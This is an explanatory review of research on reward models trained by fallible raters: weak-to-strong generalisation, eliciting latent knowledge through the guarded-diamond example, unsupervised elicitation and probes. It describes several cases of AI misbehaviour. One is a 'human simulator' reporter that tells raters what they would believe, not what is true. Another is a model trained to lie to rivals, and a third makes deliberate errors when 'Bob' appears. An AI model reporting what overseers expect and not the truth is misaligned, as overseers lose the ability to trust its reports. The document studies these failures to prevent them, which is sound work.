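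The proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. All the predictions a student could make form a set, and training picks the point in that set closest to the supervisor's labels. If the true scores are also in the set, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the true scores meet at a right angle or wider. The student's squared error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between the student's predictions and the labels. The result assumes unlimited data and a convex set, meaning that any blend of two possible students is also a possible student. The set is convex when developers train only the last layer of a network.

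It also assumes that the student could represent the truth, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop that assumption. For a linear student of this kind they find

student's error = A + inherited error,

where A is the error that would remain if all the labels were correct. The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In their example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another, which is what A = 2 plus an inherited 1 or 4 would give. The second student is less accurate than the labels it learned from.

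The supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the student will improve on it. Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine this. They construct two situations with the same inputs, the same labels and the same trained student. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Telling them apart requires some correct labels obtained independently.

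Applied to human raters, this suggests that a reward model would inherit the errors raters make because of an answer's length, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user, since a large language model can easily represent these features. It would more readily lose errors that follow no simple rule. A larger model wouldn't clearly do better, because it can represent more of the truth, which lowers A, but also more of its raters' biases. No experiment has established this pattern, and the inference is uncertain because real reward models are usually nonlinear and train with the Bradley–Terry loss, not with squared error.

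### How many weak labels are too many

The number of labels also affects whether a student outperforms its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a student that has the same features and training rule as its teacher. The student can still become more accurate than the teacher, provided the number of labels falls in the right range. With too few labels it learns too little of the task, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than the teacher, this upper limit persists under some conditions, while under others additional labels only help.

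The reward models in the 2023 experiments behaved much like this. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. Developers normally expect more ratings to improve a reward model, and they do when the mistakes are independent, but when the mistakes are shared, more ratings can bring the student closer to its supervisor's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different mathematical setting, where training on biased labels generally doesn't converge on the right answer, however the developer mixes them with other data.

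### Small models and people make different mistakes

All of these experiments depend on how well a small model stands in for a human rater. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by constructing supervisors with the same accuracy but different errors. They used a set of science questions and a linear model as the student.

In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. In another, the researchers took correct answers and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as that supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than they were. In a third, the researchers added random flips to the answers of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student's accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's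 had been before the flips, so the student had removed the random errors and kept the others.

They also made imitation as easy as possible for full language models by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every question. With ordinary training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term that had worked well before, PGR still fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

Human mistakes may be closer to this last case than a small model's are. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, mistakes included, but they get no comparable practice predicting a small model's errors. In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. With human raters the trend could reverse, because a more capable model is also better at predicting people.

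The published results also look better than they should because many of the test questions, or questions like them, probably appeared with good answers in the students' pretraining text. A student may then need only a hint about which task it is doing. Nobody has written down the answers to questions that are too hard for people, so a model would have to work them out for itself. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern because its student had never seen a label for any image, but it used photographs that people can label easily.

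Both differences suggest that a reward model trained by human raters would have a lower PGR than the experiments indicate. Burns and colleagues propose checking this with human supervisors who know less than the model, such as eight-year-olds. This would measure the effect of human errors directly, and the researchers could still look up the correct answers.

### Preferences from a different source

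A reward model also has to score outputs unlike those in its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, which differed in their prompts, answer styles and how the ratings were collected. The table shows the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama student minus that of its one-billion-parameter Llama supervisor, in percentage points. The student trained directly on the supervisor's labels.

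| Trained on | Gain on the same dataset | Gains on the two other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 1.5 (Anthropic Helpful), 4.8 (UltraFeedback) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 4.6 (HelpSteer3), 5.0 (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 5.8 (HelpSteer3), 0.6 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 0.0 (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 2.7 (Anthropic Harmless), 2.3 (RAIL) |
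| RAIL | 1.0 | 2.4 (Anthropic Harmless), 2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

A student's gain over its supervisor on familiar data poorly predicts its gain on unfamiliar data. Students trained on Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless both improved by 3.1 points on their own datasets, but the Helpful student kept its advantage on unfamiliar data, while the Harmless student lost it entirely on RAIL. With Qwen models, the student failed to beat its supervisor on its own dataset in three of six cases.

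Le and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion that these methods are fragile. Across both families of models, the student was more accurate than its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, although the gain was below one point in three of the 22. On these datasets, the students fell short of the ceiling by 6.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. Only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the student trained on correct labels from the same source, so most of the shortfall arises because one group's preferences don't fully predict another's.

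The study also shows that PGR can mislead when the supervisor and ceiling have nearly equal scores. One Qwen student improved on its supervisor by 0.82 points and had a PGR of about 10, though the maximum is supposed to be 1. The supervisor and ceiling differed by less than a tenth of a point, and dividing by such a small gap makes almost any change look large.

Le and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the student for moving its internal representations too far from those of the pretrained model. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the gain from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic Helpful and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the same penalty scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. Where the penalty helps, the results support the idea that much of what makes a student better than its supervisor was already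 in the pretrained model, and that training on weak labels can damage it.

### Misleading cues and unusual cases

Supervisors often rely on a cue that usually goes with the right answer. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the pasture behind them and fail on a cow in a desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what a student learns from such a supervisor. It compares the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data with their share in the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the two shares are equal and there are enough labels, the student always improves on the supervisor. As the shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.

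Experiments on four image datasets agreed with this, including one result that seems backwards. When a supervisor had learned from data with few unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, students gained less from a balanced set of examples than from one as lopsided as the supervisor's. The balanced set had more of these unusual cases, so the supervisor labelled more of its photographs badly.

Something similar could happen to human raters, although the study didn't involve any. People who grew up reading human writing have learned that fluent, well-organised text usually comes from someone who knows the subject, but fluency is a less reliable sign of knowledge in text from an AI system. Raters who still rely on it would be labelling a set with many more exceptions to that rule than the text they learned from, and Liu and colleagues expect the smallest gains in that situation.

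They also propose a fix that doesn't require anyone to identify the unusual cases. After the usual training, the student trains again on only the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On photographs of birds in typical and atypical surroundings, the average relative improvement was 7%, and it was 21% for the group on which the model did worst.

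### Learning which labels to trust

If some of a supervisor's labels are much better than others, the student could train on only the good ones. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer, which can carry signs of an error that the answer doesn't show. The network learns from a dataset with known answers. It then scores the supervisor's labels on a new dataset without known answers, and the student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

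In one test the supervisor, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge correctly. The largest student, with 14 billion, got these results:

| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen labels from the supervisor | 86.0% |
| The supervisor's most trusted labels | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The most trusted labels worked as well as correct ones, and about 98% of them were correct. The other rows are just as relevant to the third premise. The student was 27 points more accurate than its supervisor before it saw any labels, and it gained another 6.6 points from labels, nearly half of which were probably wrong. It can't have learned many facts from such a supervisor, so it more likely learned how to answer this type of question.

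The method also worked on maths problems and chess puzzles, but its predictions became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test it on preferences. With human raters, a developer couldn't read activations and would need other signs of reliability, such as the time spent on a comparison. The developer would also need some comparisons with known right answers to learn what those signs mean.

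Other methods rely more on the student's own judgment. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and use the student's answers to those instead of the supervisor's. The student can also learn how much weight to give each of several supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although they had no information about accuracy. These methods work only as far as the student's initial judgment is sound. If the student picked up a common misconception from human writing, it may confidently replace a careful rater's correct label with that misconception.

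### Preferences that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also give a reward model unintended preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on language models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. They gave each one a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

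To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about communion and none about agency, while Llama-based models had 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

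The same difference appears in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. To compare two of them directly, Christian and colleagues calculate a score for every word:

½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the word as an answer. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 50%, the score is 0.3 × ln 5 ≈ 0.48. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever say, for which the ratio of two tiny probabilities could be huge. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the difference mostly grew with the size of the models.

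Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both families. The difference appeared again and persisted when they changed the source and amount of preference data, so the ratings had not simply overwritten what was already in the models.

Raters who compare chatbot answers rarely have to choose between love and freedom. When the ratings don't cover a question, the reward model's answer depends on the model it started from, whether or not that answer is better than the raters' would have been. In the tenant's case, pretraining may lead a reward model to favour the summary that mentions the unpaid rent, a choice most raters would endorse if they knew more about tenancy law. But full information wouldn't make raters prefer "Freedom" to "Love", or the reverse, and a developer can get either preference from the same ratings by starting from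 a different model.

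## Whether the model learns the facts or the rater's opinion of them

A reward model may learn from pretraining that unpaid rent matters, but it probably also learns that hurried readers like smooth prose. When raters pick a smooth summary that omits the unpaid rent, the model could use either fact to score it, but the second better predicts their ratings. A reward model can therefore have information that its raters lacked and still score outputs as they would.

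The problem takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses to make predictions but that people can't see in its output.

### A guarded diamond

The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's many devices work together in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video scores highest.

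Suppose under one plan a robber puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera and walks off with the real one. The predicted video looks perfect, so raters approve of it. But the predictor could hardly have got the video right without computing that the screen would be there. Developers could try to use this information by adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reward could then depend on the answer instead of the video.

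The reporter has to learn from examples whose answers come from people who watched the videos. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Rater's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
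|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | safe | safe | safe |
| A robber takes it in full view | empty pedestal | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A robber takes it behind a screen | diamond | safe | stolen | safe |

In the first two cases, the raters are right and the reporters give the same answer. In the third, the rater is wrong, and only the human simulator's answer matches the label. Because raters share this mistake, training favours the reporter that reproduces it, no matter how many labels developers collect.

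Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this choice in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first is that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, every "robustly capable" system simulates the evaluator. They define a robustly capable system as one that earns the highest possible reward under any change of circumstances, so if the reward contains the evaluator's mistakes, such a system has to copy them almost by definition. Real reward models fall well short of that standard, and the students that outperformed their weak supervisors did so by not copying some of the supervisors' errors.

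The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or broken, and the system later has to judge programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Predicting whether a program works and predicting what the engineer would decide work equally well on the training set. A training method that selects systems only by their performance on that set may therefore produce either. The theorem establishes that this risk exists but not how likely it is, which depends on what else influences training.

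### What could break the tie

Simplicity is one candidate, since neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. The human simulator seems more complicated because it needs a working model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator's complexity is fixed, because people don't become more complicated when the predictor grows. Translation could become harder as the predictor grows, particularly if the predictor stops using concepts that people share, and at some point imitating a person would be simpler.

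A pretrained language model, however, has already learned some of what either reporter needs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) measures the simplicity of a set of answers by how probable a pretrained model finds them as a whole, so anything the model learned in pretraining adds little complexity. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model a great deal about what people believe, and it also seems to teach which beliefs are true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted two linear probes, each a weighted sum of a network's activations that predicts some property. One distinguished true statements from false ones, and the other distinguished falsehoods that people in some historical era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The two sets of weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, which suggests that the model represents "people believed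 this" separately from "this is true". Both the facts and the rater's opinion may therefore be easy to learn.

Even if the direct translator has a shorter description than the human simulator, wrong labels can cancel that advantage. Suppose its description is 20 bits shorter. If both reporters give their answers a probability of 99%, each label like the one in the table's third row takes log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 more bits to encode with the direct translator than with the human simulator. Three such labels take 19.9 more bits and four take 26.5, so the fourth gives the human simulator the shorter total. The 20-bit advantage stays fixed as the dataset grows, while the penalty from raters' shared mistakes increases.

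Developers could also penalise computing time. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for every question, whereas a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But the training questions might be so easy that the reconstruction takes little time, while the direct translator might need a lot of time to look things up in an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection weaker than the one against simplicity and leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could overcome it.

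### The robber who tampers first

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes events. If it simulates them roughly in the order they happen, it computes the theft before the video that raters will see. Suppose the robber's screen rips an hour after the theft. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because a person's conclusion depends on seeing it. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs before it answers. They could also penalise the reporter's own computation, so that it can't reduce the first penalty by redoing the predictor's work.

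In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera at noon so that it shows a safe diamond from then on, whatever happens. At one o'clock, the robber will take the diamond if there is no risk of detection and leave it otherwise. It is therefore settled at noon that raters will believe the diamond is safe, before it is settled whether anyone will steal it.

A reporter under pressure to answer early could answer "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This rule is never slower than waiting for proof that the diamond is safe, and it is sometimes faster. In training, where people are right, both conditions lead to correct answers. With this robber, the rule produces "safe" at noon, an hour before the theft. The penalty was meant to favour the honest reporter, but it favours one that fails in the case the penalty was designed for.

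Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every conceivable case, so one coherent story of how a proposal could fail is enough to rule it out. The robber example doesn't show that real training would produce such a reporter. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Learning from cases that raters judge correctly

The main reason for optimism is that training may produce the honest reporter without a special penalty. Developers would train only on cases that raters judge correctly and rely on the model to apply the same standard to harder cases, an ability researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation.

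Two studies made this look promising. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. On hard test questions, easy data gave 70 to 100% of the improvement that hard data gave, though the share could fall when the gap in difficulty was large. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on easy maths problems and used them to score solutions to hard ones. These reward models could handle harder problems in cases where models fine-tuned to write solutions did not, so judging may transfer better than answering.

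Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, and divided each benchmark into ten levels. They trained seven models on one level at a time, and most of the improvement appeared at neighbouring levels. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes left a model less accurate than before. Kordi and colleagues conclude that the 2024 studies may have overestimated the effect.

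The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Kordi and colleagues measure difficulty for language models, which had little relation to difficulty for people in most of their benchmarks. A reward model needs to generalize from what people can judge to what they can't, and questions that are easy for people seem to include many that are hard for models. The training method could matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler versions of a task and found that every method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder versions, and that reinforcement learning worked best.

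All these studies tested models on hard questions that people could still label reliably. They didn't test whether a model would learn the truth or the human mistake in cases where people would be wrong. It is also hard to identify the cases that raters judge correctly. A developer might keep only the ratings that raters were sure about, but this would remove the cases that puzzle raters without removing those that fool them, such as when the screen shows a diamond that isn't really there.

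One way to reduce the dependence on raters is to take correct labels from other subjects. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang and colleagues, uses a classifier to find questions a student model can already answer. The classifier is trained on datasets with known answers, which need not resemble the student's task. On science questions, the student scored between 89.8% and 90.7% whether the classifier had been trained on reading comprehension, common-sense puzzles or other science questions, compared with 88.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels. The gains were modest, but they barely depended on the source of the correct labels.

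### Labels from the model's own consistency

If human labels pull a model towards human opinions, developers could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself. Their algorithm begins with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time in search of a set with a high score:

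U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which should happen when the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned. The second term penalises contradictions, such as calling answer A better than B and B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

A model trained on its own labels judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The most relevant test was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% both with its own labels and with correct ones, so it had information that the annotators lacked. Examples labelled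 by the annotators failed to bring out the model's ability to do this task.

On comparisons of chat answers, a model trained on its own labels also did better than one trained on human labels, scoring 68.0% against 65.5%. This is weaker evidence of going beyond human judgment, because the correct answer in the test was the majority verdict of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The model may only have avoided the random errors of individual raters, and any mistake that most raters share would have counted as correct.

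Wen and colleagues also used the method to have a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Anthropic had reported that in an earlier version with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons. In both cases, another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the results could miss any fault that model shares.

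In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that much of the improvement needs no clever search. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one that saw many correctly labelled examples. Apparently the model mostly needed to learn what the task was. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels gave an advantage of roughly ten percentage points. They also had trouble reproducing the original algorithm. In one attempt, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%.

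A deeper problem is that consistent answers can still be false. Answers that all follow a popular misconception can be free of contradictions, and a model that has learned the misconception can predict each answer from the others. The method also can't find a standard that the model wouldn't already tend to apply. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. People still have to indicate what they want, and they can make mistakes when they do.

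### When another pattern is easier to find than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added distractions of this kind to their test data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

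In another test, the methods had to judge whether public statements were factually correct. The statements also had a political leaning, which was unrelated to their correctness. Every method except one that combined many probes produced labels that matched the political leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts. Developers should worry about a similar result from raters who agree with one political side, but here no rater was involved, and the pattern was already in the pretrained model.

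One result supports easy-to-hard generalisation. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one 87% of the time (chance is 50%). Methods that learned from unlabelled commands reached at most 75% when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they would be in practice. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the number probe reached only 67%.

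The methods also failed to recognise questions without an answer. They were about as confident in judging political opinions as in judging maths.

### Reading the answer from internal activations

A probe fitted to a model's activations might recover the correct answer even when the model's output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a mistaken person by making systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer, so a developer could in principle base a reward on such a probe.

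The probe is hard to fit without teaching it the raters' opinions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that labels of "true" and "false" rest on human knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found signs that probes fitted to such labels still track the model's own beliefs when it answers questions. A developer would want this if the model is better informed than its raters.

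*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) recreates the choice between two reporters as a game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and training rewards it for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true number and the rewarded answer always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so a probe fitted to the conversations with allies could be tracking either.

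In a Gemma model that lied to rivals every time, the probe fitted to conversations with allies ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, scoring a random conversation with a true value of 1 above one with a true value of 0 only 0.6% of the time. It had learned something that followed the expected answer rather than the truth. The model still contained information about the true number, because a second probe, fitted to both kinds of conversation with that number as the label, ranked them correctly every time.

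The first kind of probe doesn't always fail. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was, it ranked 82% and 97% of pairs correctly. In a Llama model, two probes that were perfect on allies ranked 8% and 99% of pairs correctly on the same conversations with rivals. A developer who could check probes only where raters are right couldn't tell these two apart.

The successful probe in the Gemma model had labels that developers usually lack, correctly marking conversations in which the model lied. It also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the number, the probe may only have found a stored copy of it, which is much easier than finding a conclusion the model reached by itself.

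### Telling the model how reliable its rater is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different way to keep facts and opinions apart. During training, each prompt includes a description of the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. This is meant to teach the model to adjust its answers to the description, and so to attribute errors in the feedback to a particular evaluator rather than to the task.

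In the main test, a model had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Without descriptions of the evaluator, the trained model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With them, it accepted an average of 21.6% when the evaluator was described as not suggestible at all. The model learned to use the description in six of nine training runs and did not in the other three.

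A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant. When the prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But it had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop in even-handedness.

Like correcting for mistaken beliefs, the method requires developers to know what is wrong with their raters. The addition test also favored the method, because whenever the reward for agreeing was less than 1, rejecting the wrong answer received a higher reward. The model therefore had many examples of evaluators who preferred the truth. In the vault, every rater who watches the video sees the same diamond on the screen, so the model would have no such examples.

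## Systems that perceive the world differently from people

In most of the examples so far, the reward model receives the same text or pictures as its raters. A reward model may also receive information that people can't sense, use patterns they don't notice, or miss details they see at once. A model can't learn how to use a sense from the ratings of people who lack it, so extra senses alone don't overcome the raters' limits.

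### Colour-blind raters

Suppose colour-blind raters compare pictures for customers with normal colour vision. Each picture has a lightness and a hue, which is either +1 or −1, and its true value is

lightness + 2 × hue.

The raters judge lightness correctly but can't tell the hues apart. The reward model receives both properties and scores a picture as

a × lightness + b × hue,

where a and b are the weights that training adjusts.

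The votes follow the Bradley–Terry rule with lightness as the only input, so a = 1 and b = 0 predict them exactly. If hue varies independently of lightness, any other value of b makes the predictions worse. For two equally light pictures, a model with b = 0.5 would predict that 73% of raters prefer the +1 picture, but raters split evenly. With enough votes, b therefore ends up at zero.

The model now gives a score of 1.1 to a picture with lightness 1.1 and hue −1, and 1.0 to a picture with lightness 1 and hue +1. It therefore ranks the first picture higher, although the first picture's true value is −0.9 and the second's is 3. The reward model distinguishes the hues perfectly, but its scores don't depend on them because leaving hue out is the best way to predict colour-blind people's ratings.

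The result changes if hue and lightness always go together in training. Suppose that in every training picture, lightness and hue are either both 1 or both −1. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict the votes equally well. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training changes them by equal amounts and stops at 0.5 each. This model scores the two earlier pictures at 0.05 and 1.0, so it makes the right choice, which its raters could not have made.

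That success is luck, because the colour-blind raters would have cast the same votes if the customers preferred hue −1 and the true value were lightness − 2 × hue. The model would still choose the picture with hue +1, although its true value would be −1 and the other picture's would be 3.1. Unless something other than the ratings, such as pretraining, shows which hue people like, the sign of b depends only on which hue happened to accompany light pictures.

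If hue and lightness are only loosely associated, so that some training pictures break the pattern, b = 0 is again the only perfect fit, though a model trained on few votes may not reach it. A model that could measure lightness only roughly would keep some weight on hue, because hue would help it predict how light the picture looked to the raters.

### Sex and race in medical images

Networks can detect properties in medical images that experts can't. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model built from 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. It identified the patient's sex correctly 86.5% of the time, and 78.6% on photographs from a different clinic. Accuracy at that clinic was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the centre of the retina, so the model probably relies on that region. Clinicians know of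 no feature there that distinguishes men from women. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than guessing. It also lists an earlier network, trained on almost 1.8 million images, that could tell which photograph was the man's in 97% of random pairs of one man and one woman.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that standard networks could predict patients' recorded race from several kinds of scan, including chest and hand X-rays. Experts know of nothing in such images that would reveal it, and radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Blurring the images or adding noise lowered the networks' accuracy but didn't remove the signal, which was present even in photographs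 of the screen. The source of the signal is unknown. Race is a social and legal category, and the networks may partly be detecting differences in general health between groups.

Unlike these networks, a reward model usually wouldn't be trained on labels for sex or race, but it could still learn the same features if they help predict ratings. Suppose doctors with access to patients' records rate an AI system's advice to refer patients to a specialist. For equally diseased eyes, they approve the advice for 60% of men and 40% of women. The developer deletes sex from the data and trains the reward model on only the photographs and the advice. If the model recognises sex with 86.5% accuracy, and half the patients are women, its best prediction is 57% approval for patients it classifies as men and 43% for those it classifies as women. The model would then reproduce most of the doctors' bias, and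 nobody could tell how by looking at the photographs.

If the doctors had seen only the photographs and treated equal signs of disease equally, sex would not help predict their ratings, just as hue did not in the first version of the colour example. A model trained on enough ratings would not use it, even where a fully informed doctor would.

A model can also use a feature people cannot see as a substitute for the judgment its developer wanted. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) studied retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar to find out how much a network's other predictions depend on age and sex. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that recognises age can predict blood pressure moderately well without detecting any effect of blood pressure on the eye. Similarly, a reward model could seem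 to share doctors' assessment of risk because it recognises age, and would then fail on patients who are young and ill.

### Changes that people cannot see or hear

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The effect is possible because a picture consists of many numbers. One common input size has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Someone who knows the weights can change every number by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction raises the score. The total change is

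150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5,

which under Bradley–Terry turns an even vote into a predicted 82%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by only 0.004.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial changes to pictures often exploit patterns that do predict the right answer. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The pictures labelled "cat" must therefore contain patterns that people can't see but that also occur in real photographs of cats.

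These patterns resemble hue in the second version of the colour example. They accompany what people see in the training pictures, so a network can predict the labels equally well from either. A reward model's score can therefore depend on something its raters fail to perceive, and the inheritance argument is wrong if it means otherwise. But the ratings give no reason to expect that this dependence will match true value once the pattern and the visible quality no longer occur together.

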